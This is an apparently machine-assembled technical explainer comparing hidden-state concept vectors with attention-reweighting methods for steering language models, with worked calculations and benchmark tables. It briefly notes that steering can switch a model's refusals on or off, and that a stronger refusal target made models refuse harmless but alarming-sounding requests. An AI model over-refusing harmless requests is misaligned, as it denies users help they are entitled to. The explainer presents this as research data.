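# Steering language models by hidden states or by attention: how far fixed concept vectors can follow a changing context

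## Where in a language model can steering act?

Steering a language model means changing the numbers it computes while generating text, so that the text takes on some quality or follows an instruction more closely. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, switch refusals on or off, reduce flattery and give a chatbot a personality. Steering does not change the model's weights, the billions of parameters set by training. Fine-tuning does, while prompting changes only the input text.

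The most common kind of steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it generates text. Another kind works inside attention, the part of the model that carries information from one word to another. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, argued that the first kind is inherently limited because its vectors come from examples prepared beforehand. They said these vectors cover only the traits the examples' preparer had in mind, and adapt poorly as the text unfolds. How far this is true depends on what each kind of steering changes in the model.

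### One token through one layer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta often used in steering research, has 32 layers. The list that represents one token at one layer is the token's hidden state, written h.

A standard layer does two things to h, and both times it adds the result to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the two steps roughly like this:

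h′ = h + attention(h and the hidden states of earlier tokens)

h (next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

By layer 20, a token's hidden state is its starting list of numbers plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added up to that point. This running sum is called the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. It runs in parallel units called heads, 32 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. Each head multiplies the hidden state by three matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. Queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets, and values carry the content. To update token t, the head takes that token's query and compares it with the key of every token j up to and including t itself:

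sₜⱼ = qₜ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

aₜⱼ = exp(sₜⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sₜᵢ)

The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ. Another matrix maps this output back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds up the results from all its heads.

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the third score by 1 changes the weights to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Raising all three scores by 1 leaves the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Some changes inside attention therefore have no effect.

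The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes next and processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues draw a rough distinction between attention, which routes and combines information across the text, and MLPs, which transform it and often retrieve facts. Real models also rescale the hidden state before each step and encode each token's position, which the formulas above leave out.

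### How a change reaches later tokens

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the layers again to predict the next one.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same when new text arrives. The model can therefore store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at each step. During prefill, the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. Then, during decoding, it computes a query, key and value for only the newest token, adds the key and value to the cache, and uses the query to attend to everything in the cache.

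The cache can also spread a change to later tokens. If someone adds a vector to one token's hidden state at layer 10, the layers above compute different keys and values for that token, and the cache stores them. Any later token that attends to it takes in part of the change. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe the spread as vertical, up through the remaining layers, and horizontal, into future tokens. They warn that small changes can compound if the intervention repeats at every step. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, point out that a change can also spread through the text itself, because an altered state may lead the model to write a different word, and every later step then builds on that word.

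### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Definitions of steering differ slightly. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it as a change to the residual stream during the model's computation, with the parameters fixed. Kang and Kim also use the term for changes to attention. In both cases, steering changes values the model computes, such as hidden states, queries or attention weights, but not the weight matrices.

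Zhu and Zhu distinguish prompting, which adds tokens, from steering, which modifies the representations of existing tokens. A prompt such as "answer politely" gets its own hidden states at every layer and its own entries in the cache, and later tokens give it more or less attention depending on their queries. An added vector merges into the state of an existing token, so it has no cache entry of its own.

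Fine-tuning changes the matrices that produce all these quantities, so its effect persists across inputs, but it requires training and may harm unrelated abilities. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) freeze the original weights and train small additions to the query, key, value and output matrices. They call this steering, but under the definition above it is closer to fine-tuning.

### The possible sites

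Every quantity in the formulas is a place where someone could intervene.

| Site | Typical change | What it alters directly |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Add a vector to the hidden state | The input to every later component |
| Queries | Add a vector to a head's queries | The head's attention weights |
| Keys | Scale or shift the keys of chosen tokens | The attention weights on those tokens |
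| Attention scores or weights | Raise or lower them for chosen tokens | The mix of values that the head collects |
| Values | Add a vector, or scale the values of chosen tokens | The content that the head collects |
| Head outputs | Add a vector to what a head produces | That head's contribution to the residual stream |

Some researchers also steer the output of the MLP.

Steering sites differ in how many computations they change directly. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) point out in *Don't Lose Focus* that a vector added to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together. A vector added to the queries directly changes only the attention scores. If the vector is r and its strength is λ, the score for token j changes by λ r · kⱼ / √d, where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the key dimension. Because this change depends on the key, even a constant vector has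 an effect that varies with the text.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, work out the effects of steering at the neighbouring sites, an attention head's values and keys. Adding the same vector to every value shifts the head's output by exactly that vector, whatever the text, because the attention weights sum to 1. The same edit to the keys has no effect on the attention weights, because it changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. The key edits that work therefore treat tokens differently. Belitsky and colleagues add a vector to the cached key of a single token, and Kang and Kim multiply only the keys of the instruction's tokens.

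Torop and colleagues see no broad consensus on the best site for steering. They cite a comparison by Im and Li that found the residual stream generally more effective than the separate outputs of attention and the MLP. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, argue against the residual stream because it mixes everything the model has computed so far, so a vector added there also amplifies material unrelated to the target trait. In their experiments, steering only three heads damaged the text less. The site where steering has the strongest effect may not be the one that best preserves text quality.

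The choice of where to steer also affects speed. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention is fast because it never builds the full table of attention weights. A method that edits the scores or weights needs that table, and it has to repeat the edit at each decoding step. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) avoids both problems by scaling the cached values of chosen tokens once, after prefill. Multiplying a token's value by some factor has the same effect on the weighted sum as multiplying its attention weight by that factor without renormalising.

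### Two families of method

Hidden-state steering changes the residual stream during generation, usually by adding a concept vector. This vector is a direction meant to represent a trait or behaviour, such as honesty or refusal. Researchers typically obtain it by comparing the model's average hidden states on contrasting examples. For a hidden state h and concept vector v, the steered state is h + αv, where the coefficient α sets the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. Researchers can use the same v for every prompt and every step, but they have to choose the layer, the token positions and α, often by trying many combinations.

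Attention-level steering covers two different methods that intervene inside attention. Attention reweighting makes the model attend more or less to chosen tokens already in its context. The user marks an instruction span, the prompt tokens that state what the user wants emphasised, and the method raises the weight on them, for instance by adding a bonus to their scores. It needs no concept vector, since the prompt supplies the content. The second method uses an in-head vector, which is a concept vector applied to the queries, values or outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream. In-head vectors depend on prepared examples, as hidden-state steering does.

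Kang and Kim contrast hidden-state methods with attention-level ones, but the earlier attention-level methods they name, PASTA and SpotLight, both reweight attention. Their objection to vectors derived from prepared examples seems to apply to in-head vectors too. A result in favour of "attention steering" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the method tested reweights attention or uses in-head vectors.

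### How researchers score the results

Steering studies often use three kinds of score. Trait expression measures how strongly the text shows the intended quality. Coherence measures whether the text still makes sense and reads well. Accuracy on unrelated tasks, often called utility, measures whether the model can still do things like arithmetic or exam questions. As steering strength rises, trait expression tends to rise at first, while the other two scores become more likely to fall. Oversteering means intervening so strongly that accuracy or text quality falls.

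Because traits such as sycophancy can't be checked against a list of correct answers, researchers usually ask another language model to grade the text. Izawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score each response from 0 to 100, separately for the trait and for coherence. They used 20 questions that were not used to make the vectors, combined each with ten system prompts and averaged the scores over five runs. They also checked that the judge's scores were consistent with human evaluations. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 in a similar way and adds a separate score for relevance, so that fluent but irrelevant answers lose points.

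A steered model can keep its test accuracy while its writing becomes incoherent. When Izawa and colleagues increased the steering strength, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of their six personas, even at strengths where the written answers were already incoherent. Multiple-choice questions require almost no running text, which may be why the scores did not reflect the damage. Older studies that report only a stable MMLU score have therefore not shown that their steered models write well.

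A high trait score also means little without knowing the steering strength that produced it and how much coherence was lost. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses the setting with the most trait expression among those that keep at least 90% of the baseline's coherence. Izawa and colleagues plot the two scores against each other over a range of strengths. Both approaches are fairer than comparing methods at one arbitrary coefficient, because a coefficient of 2 in the residual stream doesn't steer the model by the same amount as it does in a few heads.

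Work on attention reweighting usually measures whether the model obeys an explicit instruction, which a program can often check. IFEval, the best-known such test, has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a ban on commas. Kang and Kim report IFEval accuracy and use a language-model judge, told to ignore the formatting instructions, only to score whether the response completed the task (0 or 1) and how well it reads (1 to 5). A five-point gain on IFEval and a five-point gain in "humorousness" have no common scale, so the two families of methods are hard to compare from their published numbers.

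The judges are another weakness. Jafari and colleagues note that earlier work finds substantial agreement between language-model judges and people, but that steering studies typically rely on a single judge. Sometimes that judge comes from the same model family that supplied the training or test data, and it may then give higher scores to text in that family's style.

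## What is fixed in a pre-computed concept vector?

Researchers usually make a concept vector by subtracting the average hidden state without a trait from the average with it, a method called difference in means. In 2025 Chen and colleagues automated this process and called the results persona vectors. Kang and Kim cite that work as an example of hidden-state steering, so it is a fair test of their objection.

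### Making a persona vector

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used the procedure to build an empathy vector for Llama-3.2-3B. They had another language model write five pairs of opposing instructions, each pair with one instruction to show compassion and genuine care and one to be detached. It also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Llama answered every question under all ten instructions, which gave 400 answers.

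A model told to be cold may still write something kind, so a judge model scored each answer for empathy from 0 to 100. Karny and colleagues kept answers to the caring instructions only if they scored above 50, and answers to the detached instructions only if they scored below 50. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and also threw out incoherent answers.

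The averaging has two stages, which Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, write out in full. For each remaining answer, they average the hidden states at one layer over the answer's tokens, leaving out those of the prompt. They then average over all the answers in each group:

m₊ = mean over answers with the trait of (mean of h over the answer's tokens)

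m₋ = the same for answers without the trait

v = m₊ − m₋

A long answer therefore counts no more than a short one. The calculation gives a different v at each layer, and researchers pick the layer where steering works best. They add αv there at every generation step, as *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) describes.

The comparison group also affects what v means. *BILLY* (2025) compares answers given in a persona with answers given under a neutral instruction to be a helpful assistant. Its vector represents the difference between, say, an environmentalist and a standard chatbot, whereas the empathy vector represents that between warmth and coldness.

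### What averaging discards

If 100 answers have 200 tokens each, the procedure reduces 20,000 hidden states to one average. This discards the order of the tokens and the differences between questions. A caring reply might begin by acknowledging the friend's distress and end with advice about job applications, but the average doesn't distinguish the beginning from the end.

Those differences can be large enough to make the average a poor guide. Suppose the with-trait minus without-trait differences for two examples are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each has length 1, but their average, (0.1, 0.3), is only about a third as long and points roughly 72 degrees away from both.

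Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A vector steered more reliably the more closely the individual activation differences lined up with their average. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

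A vector can work without pointing in exactly the best direction. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from early training snapshots of the open model OLMo-3-7B. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) with those from the end of pretraining. Vectors from early snapshots could still steer the finished chat model, although later ones tended to have a stronger effect.

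### Kang and Kim's argument

In an appendix to their paper, Kang and Kim argue roughly as follows:

1. Hidden-state methods rely on signals computed beforehand or on outside datasets.
2. A vector made this way therefore represents a fixed "concept space", limited to traits that someone defined in advance.
3. The ideal steering direction may shift as the text develops.
4. Hidden-state methods therefore have difficulty adapting to the course of a particular text.

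They extend the criticism to methods that adjust their strength or switch on only for certain inputs, because these still use predefined concepts. They also criticise PASTA and SpotLight, the two attention-reweighting methods, for keeping the same settings throughout generation.

The first premise is plainly true of persona vectors. The second combines two limits. Each vector points the same way throughout a reply, and the library contains only certain traits. Preparing more vectors could remove the limit on traits, but each vector's direction would still be fixed during a reply.

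Most of the argument depends on the third premise, which Kang and Kim state only as a possibility. The steering methods in their main comparison, PASTA and SpotLight, don't use concept vectors, so the results can't show how far the ideal direction moves or how much the movement matters. The findings of Braun and of Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that a modest shift might do little harm, but this remains uncertain because neither tracked how the best direction changes over a long text.

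### Five meanings of "static"

"Static" can refer to at least five features of a steering method, and the argument needs a different premise for each.

| Fixed feature | In ordinary persona steering | Premise needed to show that it limits adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The same v at every step | The best direction moves so far that v stops working |
| Strength | The same α for every prompt and step | An α that suits one context is too weak or too strong in another |
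| Token positions | Every generated token gets the vector | Some tokens need no push, or the push damages them |
| Layer | One layer, chosen beforehand | The best layer changes with the context |
| List of traits | Only traits with a prepared vector | The text calls for a trait that no available vector can produce |

These features can vary independently. A method might keep v fixed and change α at each step, or keep both fixed and steer only some tokens. Later sections describe such methods.

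The list of traits is fixed in a weaker sense than the others. It stays the same during a reply, but a developer can add traits before the next one. Adding one with the automated procedure takes a description of the trait, a few hundred generated answers and a judge, and the resulting vector may not work.

Kang and Kim provide some indirect support for the layer premise. They rank layers by how much the model's internal representations change when they scale the instruction's keys at each layer, and find that the most influential layers differ between tasks. But this result concerns their own attention method, and the most influential layers could differ between tasks without changing in the middle of a reply.

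### The same push in different contexts

A fixed vector's effect on probabilities depends heavily on what the model was already likely to do.

Suppose a vector adds 2 to a trait's logit, or log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If the logit starts at 0, the trait's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the context makes the trait very unlikely, with a logit of −6, the probability rises only from 0.002 to 0.018. If the trait is already almost certain, with a logit of 5, it rises from 0.993 to 0.999. In all three cases, the vector multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4.

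There is evidence that real models behave in roughly this way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona answering yes-or-no questions, and added a difference-in-means vector at various strengths. They modelled the log-odds of a persona-matching answer as the sum of a starting value, a contribution from the examples, and a contribution proportional to steering strength. Predictions from this formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting.

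This account describes average behaviour on questions with two possible answers. It holds only over a limited range of strengths, and the vectors tested had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Within those limits, adding the same vector at the same strength has different effects in different contexts.

The effect is largest where the model is undecided, which may not be where the user most needs the trait, so a varying effect does not mean that the vector adapts to what the user wants. Raising the probability from 0.002 to 0.88 would take a push of 8. The same push would raise the probability in the undecided context to 0.9997, which may be far too strong if the user wanted only a hint of the trait.

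Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give a more detailed reason to doubt that one strength suits every context. They analyse a simplified language model in which each concept corresponds to a set of words. In that model, steering changes the probability of the next token z as follows:

steered p(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(α M(z))

Here M(z) measures how much more likely the token is in examples with the trait than in those without it. Tokens with a high M compete for probability. As α rises, a token's probability grows until the average M, weighted by the steered probabilities, reaches the token's own M, and then falls.

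For example, suppose three tokens have M values of 2, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The probability of the middle token peaks at 0.32 when α is 2.25, then drops as more of the probability goes to the first token. If the starting probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the peak comes at an α of only 0.14. At an α of 2.25, the first token would then have about 90% of the probability.

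Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven practical language models and found the same rise and fall. They suggest choosing the strength α according to the prompt. Their theory therefore supports Kang and Kim's criticism of fixed strength, but it doesn't show that the direction also has to change.

### The source of a vector matters

A pre-computed vector may also fail because it came from the wrong hidden states. A vector from better-chosen hidden states could then succeed, even though it would also be fixed.

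In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 20 targets: 11 things to mention, such as cats or coffee, seven styles or moods, refusing to answer, and talking nonsense. They computed each vector from 16 source prompts, then added it to the hidden state while the model answered unrelated questions, such as how to begin the day well. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the target and was still readable.

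The method of adding the vector stayed the same. What changed was the text from which Ye and colleagues took the hidden states, and whether they used its last token or averaged over all its tokens. They tried the same range of layers and strengths for each source and kept the best result. Average success rates across the three models were:

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
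| Prompt only | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Answer only | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The best source contained an instruction and a question but no answer, so its last token comes just before the model starts to respond. Text that already displayed the behaviour without a prompt worked worst.

Ye and colleagues then built sources that stopped even closer to the target. One source for dogs ended with the unfinished sentence "Mornings feel easier when I see my". The best version for all three models combined an instruction, three complete examples and an unfinished sentence like this one. The advantage also held when they chose the layers and strength on one set of questions and tested on another. The best version raised success by 25 percentage points in Llama, 32 in Gemma and 41 in Qwen, compared with averaging over answers alone.

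Their explanation is that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do. Averaging over an answer's tokens can still work because, at some of them, the model is preparing to continue in the same style. To test this, they estimated a direction from the states just before the behaviour and removed it from the prompt-and-answer vectors. Success fell from 0.53 to 0.33 in Qwen, from 0.52 to 0.31 in Gemma and from 0.23 to 0.15 in Llama.

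The hidden states just before a behaviour also contain unrelated material, such as the topic of the question and the grammar of the unfinished sentence. To remove it, Ye and colleagues propose tail subtraction. They run the final question and unfinished sentence again without the instruction or examples, and subtract the resulting hidden state from the original one. This removes much of what comes from the sentence about mornings and keeps the influence of the dog instruction.

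For vectors made by averaging, ordinary subtraction of examples without the trait gave success rates of 0.60 in Gemma, 0.35 in Llama and 0.58 in Qwen. Tail subtraction raised them to 0.86, 0.55 and 0.73. Both kinds of vector stayed fixed during generation, so a weak result from one pre-computed vector is poor evidence against pre-computed vectors in general.

It is less clear how much persona vectors would gain. The standard procedure gives the model a prompt but averages only over the answer, a combination the table above doesn't include. Ye and colleagues also note that Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about source text for a small set of persona traits. Ye and colleagues didn't test long contexts or conversations with several turns, where a shift in the ideal direction could cause the most trouble.

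### Does the model compute from the added vector?

A vector might change an answer by giving the model a new internal state to work from, or it might only make certain words more likely. The first would be more flexible, because later computation could combine the new state with whatever came next in the text.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) began by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the hidden state at one written token so that it represented a different state, without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in unrelated directions. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly,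 so the model was computing from the altered state.

Next they examined function vectors, which come from the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. They added the vector once, at the last token of the prompt, instead of at every generated token. In one test Qwen changed verbs from present to past tense, and in another Llama translated English into Spanish. The prompts contained examples with scrambled answers, and the vector had to restore the correct behaviour.

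The function vector does not seem to work by recreating the model's natural state for the task. Shih and colleagues copied that state from a correct prompt and measured each intervention against the gain from copying it at the chosen layer and every later one. Copying it at the chosen layer alone produced less than 2% of that gain. The function vector produced 54% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but it was 77 times as large in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama, as the typical difference between the model's states on correct and scrambled prompts. When they scaled it down to the size of that difference, it had almost no effect.

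In a further test, they kept the task but changed which labels stood for which answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect didn't, and part of it stayed attached to the old words. This is close to the failure Kang and Kim describe, in which the context changes and the vector's effect doesn't follow.

The main comparison covers one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. The relevant state may also be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case copying it at one place would fail anyway. A function vector for translation has to produce a particular word, but a persona vector for politeness can succeed through many different words, so sticking to old labels may matter less for the persona vector.

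## How does steering by attention weights work?

Attention reweighting strengthens the model's attention to the instruction span. If a prompt asks for a product description without commas, that span would be the words that forbid commas.

Suppose three tokens have the same attention score, so each has a weight of 0.33. Adding ln 4, or about 1.39, to one score multiplies that token's unnormalized weight by four. After softmax normalizes the weights, that token has 4 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.67, and the other two fall to 0.17 each. Every method in this section is designed to shift attention in this way. The methods differ in the size of the shift, the heads where it happens, and whether they change the weights, the scores or the keys.

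### PASTA: a fixed boost in selected heads

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, short for post-hoc attention steering approach. In selected heads, it scales down the attention weight on everything outside the span:

a′ₜⱼ = aₜⱼ / C, if token j is in the span

a′ₜⱼ = α aₜⱼ / C, if it is not

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and C makes the new weights sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.01, which is equivalent to adding ln 100, about 4.6, to the score of every token in the span. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) describes PASTA as a constant bias of this sort. With α at 0.01, a head that gave the span 10% of its attention now gives it 92%.

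A boost of this size does harm in the wrong heads, so PASTA starts by searching for the right ones. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, steered one head at a time and ranked the heads by the resulting accuracy. They kept only the heads that ranked in the top few hundred for every task. In LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, this left between 25 and 86 heads, depending on the cutoff. When they steered all the heads instead, the model did worse at writing JSON, a structured data format, than it did without steering.

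With the selected heads, LLaMA-7B's average score over the four tasks rose from 67.3 to 95.5. Putting three worked examples in the prompt raised it only to 73.5. When Zhang and colleagues left the tested task out of the head search, the score rose to 85.9.

Oversteering made GPT-J, an older model, follow a formatting instruction at the expense of the text it was given. The task was to read a short biography and give the person's occupation in JSON. PASTA raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share that also contained the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off as they steered more heads, and recommend steering between 50 and 150.

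### SpotLight: a target share of attention

PASTA applies the same boost whether or not the model is already attending to the instruction. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, made the boost depend on the shortfall. For each token and each head, their method, SpotLight, adds up the attention weights on the span to get its current share c. If c is below a target T, it adds a bias to the score of every token in the span:

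s′ₜⱼ = sₜⱼ + ln(T / c)

If c has already reached the target, the scores don't change. The method applies this rule in every head of every layer, so it doesn't need to search for which ones to steer.

Suppose the target is 0.10 and the span currently gets 0.02. The bias is ln 5, which multiplies the span's share by five, to 0.10. The weights now add up to 1.08, and after softmax rescales them the span has 0.10 / 1.08 = 0.093. In general the new share is

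T / (1 + T − c)

so the method falls a little short of its target. The gap grows for high targets. With a target of 0.5 and a span that starts near zero, the final share is only about a third.

Steering every head worked well for SpotLight but hurt PASTA. A likely reason is that PASTA changes attention more. If a head already gives the span 10% of its attention, SpotLight with a target of 0.10 leaves the head unchanged, whereas PASTA would raise that share to 92%.

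On IFEval, which tests checkable constraints, Llama-3.1-8B met every constraint on 42% of prompts without steering, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight. SpotLight also did best in the six other models that Venkateswaran and Contractor tested. PASTA's gains were much larger in its original experiments, where each task repeated much the same instruction in every prompt. IFEval's constraints change from prompt to prompt, and a set of heads chosen using one kind of instruction may not suit another.

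The target still has to be chosen carefully. Venkateswaran and Contractor told models to refuse harmful requests, then tested them on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sounded alarming. With a higher target, the models refused more of both. On IFEval, the choice of target made little difference.

### Key scaling and its sign problem

PASTA and SpotLight both have to read the attention weights before they can change them, which rules out FlashAttention. Kang and Kim avoid this by editing the cache. In the steered layers, they multiply the stored key of each instruction token by a factor α:

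k′ⱼ = α kⱼ, if token j is in the span

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by √d, so multiplying the instruction token's key by α also multiplies its score by α. The keys of other tokens and all the values stay the same.

The catch is that multiplying a number by 3 raises it only if it is positive. Take three tokens again, two of them with scores of 0, and multiply the key of the remaining token by 3:

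| Original score | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.23 | −1.5 | 0.10 |

In the second case, the edit is meant to emphasise the token but reduces its weight by more than half. Adding a positive bias avoids this problem because it raises any score.

*QUEST* (2026), a paper on the design of attention, separates a token's score into the length of its key and how closely the key's direction matches the query's. Scaling lengthens the key without changing its direction, so if the key and the query point in broadly opposite directions, scaling makes the score more negative.

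*MUDY* (2026), which describes a method for finding the key phrases in a document, reports the same problem with multiplying scores by importance weights between 0 and 1. A small weight should reduce attention, but it increases attention when the score is negative, because it moves the score closer to zero. *MUDY* therefore multiplies positive scores by the weight W and negative scores by 1 − W. A score of −0.5 then becomes −0.4 if W is 0.2 and −0.1 if W is 0.8, so the more important token gets the higher score. This solution is hard to apply to key scaling, because each stored key is used for every later query, and its score may be positive for one query and negative for another.

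Kang and Kim scale the keys by a factor of 100, so a score of 0.5 becomes 50 and a score of −0.5 becomes −50. In the three-token example, the weight ends up almost exactly 1 or almost exactly 0, depending on the score's sign. The instruction token with the highest positive score gets nearly all of the head's attention. If all the instruction's scores are negative, the instruction gets almost none.

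This may explain why Kang and Kim's results hardly changed between factors of 10 and 100,000. They instead control steering strength by changing how many layers they steer, and they drop steering at steps where it would produce an implausible word. Their gains on IFEval show that strong key scaling can help overall. How much harm the sign problem does depends on how often instruction tokens have negative scores in the heads that matter.

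### SEKA and AdaSEKA: scaling part of a key

In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) scale only the part of the key that seems to encode relevance, rather than the whole key. They call the method SEKA, for spectral editing key amplification.

To find that part, they recorded the keys of the same words in different settings. For example, they took a sentence about a portfolio manager who allocates capital across equities and bonds, and recorded the key for "capital" when the sentence stood alone, when it followed a question about what the manager allocates, and when it followed a question about a climate model. In some heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, keys shifted in a consistent direction when the question was relevant.

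For each head, Li and colleagues put the keys from the sentences alone into a matrix H and the keys from the relevant-question versions into a matrix H⁺. They then compute

Ω⁺ = HᵀH⁺ / n

where n is the number of tokens. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into directions ranked by strength, gives the directions in which the two sets of keys vary together most. The strongest of these span the relevance subspace. A projection matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies in this subspace and discards the rest. The edit is then

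k′ = k + gPk

where the gain g sets the strength. If a key is (2, 1), the subspace is the first axis and g is 0.5, the edited key is (3, 1). The full method adds a second projection with its own gain, built from the irrelevant-question keys. SEKA edits only the tokens in the span, and only in heads where the relevant and irrelevant keys differ by more than a threshold.

The edit changes a token's score by g q · Pk / √d. With a positive gain g, this change is negative if the query and the key point in opposite directions within the subspace, so SEKA can lower attention to a token it is supposed to highlight. Li and colleagues found the best gains by trial. For Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, the best gain on one task was −0.5, so shrinking the relevance part of the keys worked better than enlarging it. The sign problem could explain this, but so could other causes.

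A single subspace may not suit every task. AdaSEKA, the adaptive version, keeps four sets of directions, which Li and colleagues call experts. One comes from the question-and-sentence data above and the others from three existing datasets, with 200 samples for each expert. When a prompt arrives, AdaSEKA takes the query q of its last token in each head and measures how well it matches the five strongest directions of each expert m:

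cₘ = Σₖ (q · uₘₖ) σₘₖ

Here uₘₖ is a direction and σₘₖ is its strength. AdaSEKA divides every cₘ by the largest in absolute value, adds up the experts' projections weighted by the results, and uses this sum in place of P. It calculates the sum once per prompt, so the steering adapts to each prompt but doesn't change as the reply is generated.

### PRISM-Δ: values as well as keys

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, argue that SEKA's subspaces pick up structure common to relevant and irrelevant text. They remove it by subtraction, with H⁻ for the keys recorded after an irrelevant question:

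Ω_Δ = Hᵀ(H⁺ − H⁻) / n

A direction that behaves the same way in both cases cancels out. The method resembles difference in means, the usual way to compute a concept vector, but it isolates relevance to a question rather than a trait such as empathy.

PRISM-Δ also replaces SEKA's choice between steering a head and leaving it alone with a weight for each head:

w = ln(1 + exp(D − δ))

D is the average distance between the head's relevant and irrelevant keys, and δ is a constant. The edits are

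k′ = k + g_K w P_K k

v′ = v + g_V w P_V v

with separate projections and weights for keys and values. The basic version of PRISM-Δ edits only keys, and a variant edits both.

Ge and colleagues say the head weights reduce the influence of noisy heads, but the effect seems mild, at least in the small model Qwen3-4B. They report an average D of 0.137 for this model, which gives a weight of 0.72 when δ is 0.08. A head whose keys didn't differ at all would still get a weight of 0.65. When they gave every head a weight of 1, accuracy at naming occupations fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, but some of that drop could be the result of stronger steering overall.

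### How well key editing works

Li and colleagues and Ge and colleagues both used the same three tasks, adapted from the PASTA experiments. In the first, the model reads a biography with the first sentence highlighted and names the person's occupation. In the second, the prompt gives an old fact and then a new one that contradicts it, for example that a basketball player now plays baseball. The new fact is highlighted, and the model passes if it gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In the third, the model rewrites a biography with "they" in place of "he" and "she", and the instruction is highlighted. The score is the share of pronouns changed multiplied by the share of other words kept. Li and colleagues introduced this score because the original one gave full marks to an empty answer.

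The table gives scores in percent.

| Method | Occupation, Qwen3-8B | New fact, Qwen3-8B | Pronouns, Qwen3-8B | Pronouns, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.2 | 39.0 | 98.0 | 41.3 |
| Asterisks around the span | 80.6 | 56.2 | 98.1 | 38.9 |
| PASTA, best of three set-ups | 86.3 | 92.7 | 98.9 | 67.4 |
| SEKA | 88.7 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 81.5 |
| AdaSEKA | 88.5 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 93.8 |
| PRISM-Δ, keys only | 89.6 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 89.1 |
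| PRISM-Δ, keys and values | 89.1 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 90.2 |

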